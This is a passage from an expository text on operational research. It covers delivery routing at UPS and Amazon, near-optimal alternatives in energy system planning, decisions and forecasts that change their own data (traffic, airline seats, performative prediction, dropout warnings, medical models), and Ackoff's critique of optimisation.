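These changes made the routes usable without simply reproducing what the drivers had been doing. ORION saves money mainly by avoiding second visits to the same neighbourhood and by adjusting the base route better than most drivers do. The team also found that some of the company's long-standing methods and performance measures worked against its aims, so someone had to work out which existing practices reflected real constraints and which were mistakes.

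### What ORION saved

ORION cost $295 million to develop and deploy, and had saved $320 million by December 2015. UPS expected it to save $300 million to $400 million and 100 million miles of driving a year once all 55,000 American drivers used it. A finance group outside the project estimated and verified the savings.

The savings are measured against UPS's earlier practice, and the optimiser did not produce all of them. In the first full test, at a centre with about 20 drivers in York, Pennsylvania, results did not improve until the team corrected the company's data and maps and trained the staff. Preparing one route took an average of six days' work. Planners also learned from ORION how long each route would take, which helped them divide packages among the vans better. As with the paint factory's buffer stock, UPS might have achieved some of these gains without an optimiser, although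 it would probably not have corrected its maps so thoroughly for any other purpose.

Holland and colleagues admit that ORION misses many things a person would easily notice and that some drivers can still do better. Transport Topics reported in *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* that UPS continued to encourage drivers to use their own judgement. Field experiments could measure how often such overrides help. According to a UPS press release, a later version recalculates routes during the day as traffic and orders change.

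### The Amazon routing challenge

In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition to write programs that capture drivers' knowledge of their routes. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which came from routes that Amazon drivers completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. Competitors received 6,112 routes, with the travel times between stops and the order in which the driver visited them. Amazon had rated each route high, medium or low, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. The programs had to predict the order of stops on 3,072 further routes, all rated high.

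The score measured how far a proposed order of stops was from the driver's, with zero for a perfect match. *Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Winkenbach and Merchán, 2021) explains that it was the product of two measures. *Sequence deviation* compares the order of the stops and ignores the distances between them. *Edit distance with real penalty* counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one order into the other, and gives more weight to changes that involve distant stops. Finding a faster route than the driver's therefore did not improve the score.

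*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) describes the winning entry in Amazon's routing competition. The team first computed the fastest possible routes for the stops on 1,107 highly rated routes on which the driver delivered every package. The drivers' routes took 12.9% longer on average, an extra 23 minutes of travel. Drivers usually finished one of Amazon's small planning zones before starting the next, but the fastest routes did not. The team therefore added constraints on the zones and used an ordinary route optimiser for the rest. They based the order of the zones partly on the most similar past route and partly on patterns in the zones' code numbers.

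| Route | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Fastest route | 0.070 |
| Fastest route that finishes each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| With the learned constraints on the order of zones | 0.020 |
| With the driver's actual order of zones | 0.005 |

The last row uses information that a competitor would not have, but it shows that the order of the zones explains most of the difference between the fastest routes and the drivers'. In the competition itself, an earlier version of the program scored 0.0248, and the next two teams, who also grouped stops by zone, scored 0.0353 and 0.0391. The winning program was a traditional optimiser with better constraints, although the organisers had asked for methods that would outperform traditional optimisation, as Cook, Held and Helsgaun recall in *Just Passing Through*, their web page about the contest.

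The constraints listed in the data were less useful. Some packages had delivery windows, and the drivers missed 647 of them, almost as many as routes computed without regard to the windows, which missed at most 695. Adding the windows to the full set of learned constraints worsened the score from 0.0199 to 0.0215. The drivers seem to have treated the delivery windows as flexible, but they mostly followed an order of zones that the data did not list as a rule.

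This does not prove that the drivers' routes were better than the fastest ones. Amazon rated only the routes that drivers took, and nobody drove the fastest ones. Some of the extra 23 minutes may have gone toward easier parking or safer roads, and some may have been wasted. The drivers also started from routes that Amazon's software proposed, and Amazon did not release those routes. Cook and colleagues therefore could not tell how much their constraints reflected the drivers' knowledge rather than the rules in Amazon's software.

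### Learning constraints from past decisions

The winners found their constraints by studying maps and lists of zones. *Inverse optimisation* automates some of this work by looking for an objective and constraints that would make people's past decisions optimal or nearly optimal. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making* (2026) applies it to the Amazon routes, using only the travel times and zones. The method recovers readable decision rules and predicts new routes substantially better than models that only learn a cost for travelling between each pair of stops. Such costs can make a particular road look slow, but they cannot directly represent a rule about the order of whole zones.

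Readable rules are useful because a planner can check them and remove the ones that only reflect habit. Without that check, a model trained to imitate UPS's drivers would have learned their habit of returning to the same neighbourhood as well as their good sense about schools.

Past decisions also contain no evidence about limits that never affected them. If a bridge is too low for the vans but no sensible route has gone near it, the records look the same with or without the limit. When the depot moves and the fastest route goes under the bridge, a model built from those records does not rule it out.

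## Solutions that cost almost the same

A planner who can't list everything a model leaves out may still notice a fault in a finished plan, as Anne Dantzig did when she saw the bran. But a single optimum gives the planner only one plan to look at, and if she rejects it, she doesn't know whether the next acceptable plan costs 1% more or 50% more.

In 1979 the engineer E. Downey Brill argued that optimisation models for public planning should give people a set of alternatives to compare. He, Chang and Hopkins explained why in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (1982). Some important issues are left out of models because they are qualitative, unknown or not revealed by decision makers. Many solutions are nearly equal on the issues in the model but "drastically different from each other" as decisions, so some may be much better than others on the issues left out.

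In symbols, let c(x) be the modelled cost of a plan and u(x) the money value of everything the model omits, so that f(x) = u(x) − c(x). The best plan, d, is worth at least as much as the model's optimum, m, which gives

c(d) − c(m) ≤ u(d) − u(m)

The best plan's extra cost over the cheapest plan can't be more than its advantage on the omitted aims is worth. If no plan has an advantage worth more than 5% of the lowest cost, the best plan costs at most 5% more than the cheapest, provided the model has the costs and constraints right.

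The method now called *modelling to generate alternatives* searches for different solutions that cost almost the same as the cheapest one. The modeller first finds the lowest cost, c*, and chooses a margin ε, such as 5%. The modeller then makes cost a constraint, c(x) ≤ (1 + ε)c*, and replaces the original objective with one chosen to produce solutions as different as possible from those already found. Solutions that meet the new constraint are called *near-optimal*.

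### Wind farms and solar parks

Suppose a region needs 60 units of electricity in winter and 60 in summer. A wind farm supplies 2 units in winter and 1 in summer, and costs €19 million a year. A solar park supplies 1 unit in winter and 2 in summer, and costs €10 million. With W wind farms and S solar parks, the model is

minimise 19W + 10S subject to 2W + S ≥ 60, W + 2S ≥ 60 and W, S ≥ 0

The optimum is 20 installations of each type, at a cost of €580 million. To explore the alternatives, the modeller sets a budget and finds the smallest and largest number of each type possible within it. Fractions stand for smaller installations.

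| Margin | Budget (€ million) | Wind farms | Solar parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 580 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 585.8 | 14.2 to 20.4 | 19.8 to 31.6 |
| 5% | 609 | 0 to 22.1 | 19.0 to 60.9 |

A plan with 60 solar parks and no wind farms costs €600 million, only 3.4% more than the optimum. It is the better plan if having no wind farms is worth more than €20 million a year to the residents. Avoiding solar parks is much more expensive. Replacing a wind farm with two solar parks keeps the winter supply constant and adds €1 million to the cost, while replacing a solar park with two wind farms to keep the summer supply constant adds €28 million.

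The two ranges can't be combined freely, since a plan without wind farms needs at least 60 solar parks. But any mixture of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal, because the cost and the constraints are linear. The plan halfway between the optimum and the all-solar plan has 10 wind farms and 40 solar parks, and costs €590 million.

The optimum is also sensitive to cost assumptions. If wind farms cost 6% more than the model assumes, the cheapest plan has none. An analyst who solved the model for many different costs would discover this, but would almost never see the halfway plan, because it is not at a corner of the feasible set. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) points out more generally that optima for varied inputs may not be near-optimal for the original inputs, and don't necessarily represent the plans that are.

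Brill and his colleagues used a different search, called "hop, skip and jump". It minimises the total of all the variables that earlier solutions used, so that unused ones enter the plan. It fails in this example because the optimum already uses both technologies and is the plan with the fewest installations. When there are many options and the optimum uses few of them, the search has more unused ones to bring in. In a report, Chang, Brill and Hopkins describe further methods, including a random search, and test them on wastewater treatment planning.

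### Near-optimal power systems for Europe

Energy researchers have since applied the idea to much larger models. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) divides Europe into 100 regions and looks for the cheapest power system with no carbon emissions. That system costs €246 billion a year and gets more than half of its electricity from offshore wind. The paper then finds the least and the most of each technology that a system could include if its total cost were allowed to exceed this minimum by margins from 0.5% to 10%.

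| Extra cost allowed | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Changes of about 200 GW in onshore wind and 150 GW in offshore wind |
| 1% | A third less solar capacity |
| 4% | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% | No offshore wind |
| 10% | No solar power |

Even at 10% above the minimum cost, the system still needed more than 500 GW of onshore or offshore wind power, some hydrogen storage and some new transmission lines. Batteries were never essential. These findings are arguably more useful to a government than the optimum, because they show where it can compromise. Doing without onshore wind adds only 4% to the cost, but that is nearly €10 billion a year.

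Other models give similarly wide ranges. *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives* (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) compares six studies of European and American systems. At a margin of 2%, wind capacity could change by up to 47% of the optimum's total renewable capacity, and solar by up to 68%. *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) maps a European electricity model that includes gas power stations. At a margin of 5%, onshore wind ranged from 236 to 535 GW and fixed solar panels from 184 to 1,290 GW, while gas capacity could not fall below 220 GW.

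### How much the searches miss

A search that returns a list of alternatives may overlook others that someone would have preferred. In *ORACLE*, Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025) measured how much such searches overlook, using the capacities of six kinds of power plant in a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050. Their own method keeps two approximations of the near-optimal region. The inner one contains every mixture of the plans found so far, and the outer one contains everything not yet ruled out. In each round, the method takes the point of the outer region farthest from the inner one and finds the near-optimal plan closest to it. The inner region then grows, the outer one shrinks, or both. The largest remaining distance between the two regions is the maximum error of the approximation.

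This distance fell to 1 GW after 30 rounds and 0.1 GW after 144. None of five older methods reached 1 GW in 200 rounds. The hop, skip and jump method barely improved, and the best three, which rely on random directions or on minimising and maximising each technology, reached about 4.5 GW. Those three had found regions nearly as large as ORACLE's, so they did poorly in large part because they could not prove that little was missing.

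A list of plans can still mislead if it has gaps. Turan and colleagues found a near-optimal plan with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas, but the closest plan from the minimum-and-maximum search had a lot of wind and no solar. Someone reading only the list from that search might conclude that a balanced system was too expensive. Mixing the listed plans would reduce this risk.

ORACLE slows as the rounds accumulate. In Hajikazemi and Steinke's European model, choosing the next point took more than eight hours by round 94. They proved that the farthest point is always at a corner of the outer region, and checking the corners instead took at most seven seconds. After 247 rounds, they had mapped eight capacities to within 4% of each one's range.

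### What the United Kingdom built

*Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) compares a least-cost plan for the United Kingdom's electricity system with how the system actually developed from 1990 to 2014. The model used actual fuel prices, construction costs and demand where records existed, so that bad forecasts would not explain the difference. Trutnevyte then calculated the cost of the real system using the same figures.

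Over the whole period, the real system cost 16% more than the optimum at a discount rate of 3.5% a year (the rate at which the model reduces the weight of later costs) and 12% more at 8%. Across 500 runs per rate with randomly varied inputs, the excess was 13% to 23% at the lower rate and 9% to 17% at the higher one.

The main difference was the "dash for gas" of the early 1990s, when companies quickly built many gas power stations, while the optimum had more coal and nuclear power. The dash was partly a result of policy, because the regulator wanted new companies to compete in a market dominated by coal. It let distributors pass the cost of the new stations' electricity on to customers, despite evidence that this electricity could be more expensive than that from the plants they replaced. Later, climate policy brought in renewable sources, which nothing in the model favoured.

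The 9–23% difference in modelled cost does not measure how far the real decisions fell short. Some of it paid for competition and lower emissions. Some of it arose because the model's plan took account of the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after 2008, which nobody knew about at the time. The model also left out the costs of air pollution and of storing nuclear waste, which made coal and nuclear power look cheaper than they were.

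Trutnevyte concluded that cost optimisation does not approximate the real transition, although cost remains one of its main drivers. She recommended using large numbers of near-optimal plans to find the limits of what might happen, because any single plan would match the future only by luck. The real system's costs did fall within the range of her own near-optimal plans. But a planner in 1990 would have had to guess the margins, whereas she set them at 23% and 17%, the largest cost excesses she had found, so the real system could hardly have fallen outside them.

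### Insight, not numbers

People need an explanation of a range such as "0 to 22 wind farms" before they can rely on it. *The Purpose of Mathematical Programming is Insight, Not Numbers* (Geoffrion, 1976) argues that in strategic planning, the purpose of an optimisation model is to help people understand how a system behaves. A solver finds the best solution for one set of inputs but doesn't show why it is best, so a manager who has only the numbers must take the model on faith. To address this, Geoffrion proposed a second model, simple enough to solve by hand.

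His example was a manufacturer with one plant in California and about 65 possible sites for warehouses. The full model had more than 1,400 yes-or-no variables, and its optimum was 24 warehouses. The simple model spread the customers evenly over the country. More warehouses mean higher fixed costs but shorter deliveries, and the best number is proportional to

(customer density × freight rate ÷ fixed cost per warehouse)^(2/3)

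The simple model gave about 41 warehouses, far from the full model's 24, but it captured what drives the number. It implied that a 7% rise in delivery rates should raise the full model's 24 warehouses to 25.1, and the full model gave 25. In the simple model, any number from about 33 to 51 would also keep the total of fixed and delivery costs within 1% of its minimum, a flat optimum like that of the order quantity.

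Geoffrion treated such explanations as hypotheses to test. Another of his simple models implied that the cost of shipping goods from the plant to the warehouses hardly mattered. When he halved those shipping rates in the full model, the optimal number of warehouses rose from 24 to 28. He realised that this had also halved the differences in rates between sites. When he instead subtracted the same amount from every rate, the optimal number rose by only one.

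### Choosing a margin and judging the alternatives

Critics can fairly call the margin arbitrary, because the inequality at the start of this section requires it to be at least as large as the best plan's advantage on the omitted aims, and nobody can calculate that advantage. According to Trutnevyte, earlier studies had allowed margins of between 10% and 30%. The only evidence she found on what people would accept came from interviews in Switzerland, where various stakeholders said they would accept costs 30% higher for goals such as energy independence. They may be less willing to actually pay that much. A modeller can partly avoid choosing a margin by reporting the lowest extra cost at which each option becomes possible, such as the 4% for doing without onshore wind. People can then debate whether the option is worth the extra cost.

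The number of alternatives is another difficulty. Trutnevyte's random runs produced 250,500 plans for each discount rate, and she picked the nine most different to examine in detail. Lombardi and colleagues think most energy studies still report a single optimum partly because stakeholders demand simple results. The other reasons they give are heavy computation and a lack of awareness that an optimum can mislead. They concede that a single optimum may be enough for someone who wants only a rough idea of the total cost. Anyone choosing what to build still has to choose among the alternatives, and settling on a plan that everyone can accept is closer to satisficing than to optimising.

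A more serious problem is that the alternatives share the model's errors. The model of wind farms and solar parks counts electricity by the season, so its all-solar plan meets the winter requirement in the model but would leave the region without electricity on winter evenings. No plan in the table has been checked against evening demand. Searching for extremes probably makes such failures more likely, because a plan that uses as little wind as possible depends heavily on whatever the model gets wrong about solar. Neumann and Brown present the method as a way to allow for simplifications in a model's equations. It does this well when the model leaves out an aim, because people can choose another plan. But it helps with a missing constraint only if someone notices the fault, and all the alternatives may have the same fault.

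Wrong price assumptions are easier to allow for. In *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) planned investments for an industrial energy system in Germany under several scenarios for energy and carbon prices. They accepted a plan only if its cost was close to the minimum for every scenario. The best such plan never cost more than 2.2% above the minimum, while plans optimised for one scenario could cost up to 30.9% more than necessary in another. When they accepted plans costing up to 3.5% above the minimum, the capacity ranges across those plans were on average about 60% as wide as with a 10% limit.

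Much of that width came from surplus capacity that sits mostly idle, like the last 0.9 of a solar park in the table above. A wide range can therefore overstate how much real choice there is.

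## Decisions that change the situation they were computed for

The German industrial planners could allow for several possible energy prices because those prices did not depend on their plan. In many problems, however, people respond to a decision, and their response changes the data it was based on.

### Two roads

Suppose 2,000 drivers go to work each morning by one of two roads. Road A always takes 20 minutes. Road B takes 10 + n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. One morning 500 drivers use B, and it takes them 15 minutes. A navigation service measures both times and advises everyone to take B. That is good advice for any one driver, but if all 2,000 follow it, B takes 30 minutes.

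| Drivers on B | Minutes on B | Minutes on A | Total for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 | 20 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 40,000 |
| 500 | 15 | 20 | 37,500 |

With 1,000 drivers on each road, nobody can save time by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Total travel time is lowest with 500 drivers on B, which is where the service started. One more driver on B would then spend 15 minutes there and delay the other 500 by a hundredth of a minute each, or 5 minutes altogether. The trip would therefore add 20 minutes to the total, the same as a trip on A.

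If route B takes t(n) minutes when n drivers use it and route A always takes a minutes, the equilibrium is where t(n) = a, but total travel time is lowest where t(n) + n·t′(n) = a. The extra term is the delay that a driver on B causes to others. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that because drivers ignore this delay, planners can't rely on them to minimise congestion, even though each minimises his or her own travel time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a similar example to make the point that this can happen without anyone gaming the system.

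The same distinction applies to other decisions. Let s stand for the circumstances, such as travel times, and let S(x) be the circumstances that follow from decision x. An ordinary optimisation measures s once and maximises g(x, s). If the model is otherwise correct, the true value is

f(x) = g(x, S(x))

A decision x* is *stable* if it maximises g(x, S(x*)), so it still looks best in the circumstances it has produced. It is *optimal* if it maximises g(x, S(x)). Sending 1,000 drivers to B is stable, but the optimal decision is to send 500, which is not stable because B then looks faster.

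### Forecasts that come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the events it described. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in the 1950s, as the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, and both lie in the same range, at least one forecast comes true after publication. On a graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

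Finding that forecast by trial and error may not work. Suppose the service publishes a time for B, and a forecast of 20 minutes attracts 1,000 drivers. Each extra minute in the forecast makes 50 more drivers choose A. If the service publishes 15 minutes, B takes 22.5 minutes. If it publishes 22.5 the next day, B takes 18.75, and the forecasts gradually approach 20. But if each extra minute makes 100 more drivers choose A, a forecast of 15 produces 25 minutes, a forecast of 25 produces 15, and the forecasts alternate between the two indefinitely.

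In *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026) note that studies have found such oscillations and congestion with real-time route guidance. For parallel roads between two points, they derive a class of traffic-information signals to drivers that guarantees a single, stable equilibrium without congestion.

### The Lucas critique

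Economists met the same difficulty when they used statistical models to choose government policies. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote the standard model as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's policy, e is a random shock and θ is a list of fixed numbers, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data and then simulated other policies. Lucas objected that θ reflects choices people made while expecting the old policy to continue. A new policy changes their expectations, so their choices change, and θ with them. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

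One of Robert Lucas's examples concerns household spending. Suppose, using invented numbers, that households spend 90% of any income they expect to last and save temporary windfalls. If lasting differences account for a third of the past variation in income, a statistician will find that households spend 30 cents of each extra dollar (0.9 × 1/3). This estimate gives good forecasts as long as income keeps varying in the same way. If the government wants each household to spend $90 more a month, the estimate implies that it should pay each one $300 a month. But households that know the payment is permanent will spend $270 of it.

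Lucas mainly argued against the belief that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. In past data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But once workers expect inflation, they ask for higher wages, and the gain in employment disappears.

A model that forecasts well may still be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Forecasters often re-estimated their models and adjusted them after recent errors. Lucas thought this sensible, but it made short-term forecasts accurate without showing what a different policy would do. He concluded that simulations with these models could "in principle, provide no useful information" about the consequences of other policies. That is too strong where behaviour hardly depends on the policy, and Lucas himself expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. How much θ changes is an empirical question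 that can't be answered with data from a single policy.

### Airline seats

Updating a model with new data can even make its decisions worse. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) describes a flight with 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a discount fare of 0.7. The airline protects some seats, meaning it refuses to sell them at a discount. In its model, there are two groups averaging 75 customers each, one that buys only discount tickets and one that buys only full-fare tickets. In fact there are three groups averaging 50 each. The first to arrive buy only discount tickets, the next buy a discount ticket if they can and a full-fare one otherwise, and the last buy only full-fare tickets.

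The model's optimum is to protect 70 seats, while the true optimum is 95. With exactly 50 customers in each group, protecting 70 seats earns 91 and protecting 95 earns 98.5.

The airline then re-estimates full-fare demand from its sales. When more discount seats are available, flexible customers buy them and full-fare sales fall. The airline interprets this as lower demand for full-fare tickets and protects fewer seats on the next flight. In simulations of 2,000 successive flights, the number of protected seats fell towards its worst possible value. With no protected seats, the first two groups would fill the plane, leaving no seats for the last group, and revenue would be 70. In the published version, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) give general conditions under which this kind of decline occurs.

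### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of machine-learning models that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In this theory, θ is the list of a model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model with those parameters. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a case z, its *performative risk* is

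PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest average loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

Perdomo and his colleagues use a biased coin to illustrate the difference between a stable model and the model with the lowest error, and the same formulas fit a video site. The site forecasts that a football fan will watch a match with probability 0.5 + θ, and anyone else with probability 0.5 − θ. It displays the match more prominently to people with high forecasts, so the true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. At θ = 0.25, the forecast for fans is 75% and 75% of them watch, so the model is stable. At θ = 1/3, the forecast for fans is 83% and only 77% watch, but the average squared error is lower (0.183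 against 0.188). The more extreme forecasts make people's behaviour more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the gap between forecast and outcome adds.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, in contrast to learning. The optimal model maximises only the site's accuracy, and viewers may not benefit from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model.

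Perdomo and his colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ equals β, so the distance is guaranteed to shrink if raising the forecast by a minute changes the outcome by less than a minute. The forecasts for road B met this condition when 50 drivers responded to each minute (ε = 0.5), but not when 100 did (ε = 1).

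If the data respond only weakly to the model, the stable and optimal points are also close together, but otherwise they may not be. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which retraining converges to the point with the highest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any online learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This makes stability easier to reach, but doesn't guarantee that the stable model is good.

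Experiments can measure how strongly a real system influences its own data. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange search results at random for more than 80 people, over five months and about 57,000 queries, in *An engine not a camera*. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average. A search engine that ranked pages by their clicks, without adjusting for position, would partly be learning the effects of its own earlier rankings.

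### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

If a warning leads to effective help, the outcome it predicted should not happen. In 2012 Wisconsin's education department launched a system that estimates each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labels the student low, moderate or high risk. The department recommended that schools help high-risk students first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of the system's records. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and under 70% of high-risk students, so the system ranked students well.

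To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students just above and below the high-risk cut-off. Their scores were nearly the same, so a difference in graduation rates would probably be due to the label. The researchers estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the label may have had no effect.

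According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no set guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did, so it is hard to know whether the help failed or students never received it. The accuracy of the labels is a mixed sign, because very effective help would have brought the high-risk group's graduation rate closer to other students'.

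Perdomo and his colleagues also argued that data about schools and districts alone would have identified students at least as suitable for help. Their argument is relevant to the wider case against predictive optimisation, the practice of basing decisions about people on predictions of their individual futures.

### Accuracy after deployment

A medical prediction model can look accurate even when using it harms patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and decides to reserve it for those a model predicts will live longest. Suppose that with treatment, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% of those with slow-growing ones survive six months. Without it, the figures are 20% and 70%. The model predicts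 shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the only patients it helps. The survival gap between the groups then grows from 30 to 50 percentage points, and the model appears to distinguish them better.

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that, for example, 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because if the same forecasts are right both times, the patients' outcomes have not changed.

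A useful model can look inaccurate when treatment prevents the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment saves 40 of those. Only 20 of the warnings then look correct in the records. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect with a published hospital model. The model's measured accuracy dropped sharply as treatment became more frequent and effective, although its real predictive ability was unchanged. Retraining the model on such records could cause it to classify these patients as low-risk and stop flagging them.

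### Plain change over time

An optimum can also go out of date when nobody has reacted to it. If roadworks lengthen road A to 25 minutes, the best number of drivers on B rises from 500 to 750. Under the old division, drivers spend 45,000 minutes in total instead of 44,375. Solving the model again fixes this, because the roadworks do not depend on the plan. An old optimum usually still gives nearly the best result if the objective is as flat as the one for the order quantity.

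To tell whether a decision caused a change in the data, an analyst needs to know whether the data would have changed under another decision. In the theory of Perdomo and colleagues, a given model always produces the same distribution, so any change in the data while the model stays the same must have another cause. In practice, such a change may also come from people adapting slowly to the model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect changes caused by a model's own predictions.

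Accuracy figures alone rarely show whether acting on a model's predictions has changed the outcomes. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a model that predicts deaths after surgery did slightly worse on later patients. Clinicians had acted on some of its predictions, but the later patients also differed from those in the original data.

Acting on a model's predictions can also hide changes that have other causes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that uses a model to predict patients' chances of survival. If a patient's chance is below 10%, the hospital denies them a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. If the machines improve, some of these patients might survive with one, but the hospital's records won't show this because none of them receive the treatment.

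### Remedies and their costs

Regular re-solving is usually the easiest remedy, and it handles change that the decision did not cause well if new data arrive quickly, but they often arrive slowly. Wisconsin retrained its system every year but had to wait for students to reach graduation, so the 2020–21 model for eighth-graders used data on students who had been in that grade between 2011 and 2016. When people react to the decision, successive solutions can oscillate, get steadily worse or settle on a stable but poor choice.

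Another remedy is to include the response to a decision in the model. An early example, *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, simulates monetary policies while letting people's expectations change with the policy. This partly answers Ackoff's charge that OR practitioners try to "predict and prepare" for a future that their own decisions help create. This approach requires further assumptions, in this case that people form their expectations rationally. The airline's losses came from a wrong assumption of this kind.

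Even a correct model of how people respond doesn't make them cooperate. With 500 drivers on B, any one driver on A could save 5 minutes by switching. A toll on B that drivers consider as bad as 5 minutes' delay would remove that incentive. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) proposes taking turns instead. In the example, each driver would use B one day in four and average 18.75 minutes, compared with 20 minutes at equilibrium. Drivers would have to accept the slower road on the other three days.

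Experiments can show how a situation responds to a decision without assuming the answer, and *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends randomised ones where feasible. But experiments take time, and some people go without whatever is being tested. Ansari and colleagues warn that once doctors rely on a model's output, withholding it from randomly chosen patients may put those patients at risk. They propose estimating the effect of treatment from ordinary records instead, but this requires the untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome.

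Small experiments can also mislead. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them. The two roads show a simpler version. If the navigation service tests its advice on 20 of the drivers on A, road B takes 15.2 minutes and each of them saves nearly 5 minutes. The test doesn't show that B will take 30 minutes when everyone gets the same advice.

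## The systems-thinking critique of operational research

In the two-road example, the navigation service's decision was clear from the start. People who run organisations often start with something vaguer, such as falling profits or angry customers, and someone has to turn this into a defined problem before anyone can model it. From the late 1960s, several founders of OR argued that the worst mistakes happen at this stage, where no calculation can detect them. The best known was Russell Ackoff, who co-wrote one of the first OR textbooks and later declared the subject dead.

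### Ackoff before and after

In *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, Ackoff and Sasieni (1968) took a confident view of optimisation. They accepted that a model never describes a problem exactly, so its optimum is never the single best solution to the real problem. But they held that if the model represents the problem well, its optimum is a good approximation to the real one, and in any case much better than the practice it replaces. They also told analysts to look beyond the problem as managers stated it, compare the predicted results with those of existing practice, and update solutions as conditions changed.

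The claim about approximation restates the 2ε bound in words, so it holds only under the same conditions. The claim about existing practice needs evidence in each case, as the reappraisal of the paint factory's rule showed.

By 1972 Ackoff had lost patience with his profession. INFORMS's *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009) quotes him telling a joint meeting of three societies that such meetings were wakes, with speeches about "how messes were murdered by reducing them to problems". Problems, he said, were then murdered by reducing them to models, and models by too much mathematics. In *Optimization+objectivity=opt out* (1977) he blamed two habits, optimization and objectivity, and he returned to both in *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979).

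Ackoff used the term *mess* for what managers actually face. His 1979 paper, as quoted in *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems*, describes "complex systems of changing problems that interact with each other". In his usage, a problem is a piece that analysis has extracted from a mess, so it already reflects someone's choice about what to leave out. The quotations site WIST quotes another line from the same paper, "Managers do not solve problems, they manage messes." One of his main examples was city life. Ramage and Shipp (2020) explain in *Russell Ackoff* that he thought health, crime, education, transport and racial tension could improve only if planners treated them together.

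Ackoff made two criticisms of optimisation itself. He argued that a model's optimal solution is optimal for the real problem only if the model is perfect, so analysts should never use the model to evaluate its own solution. He also argued that solutions go out of date, so an organisation gains more from being able to learn and adapt than from having the best solution to a problem that has since changed.

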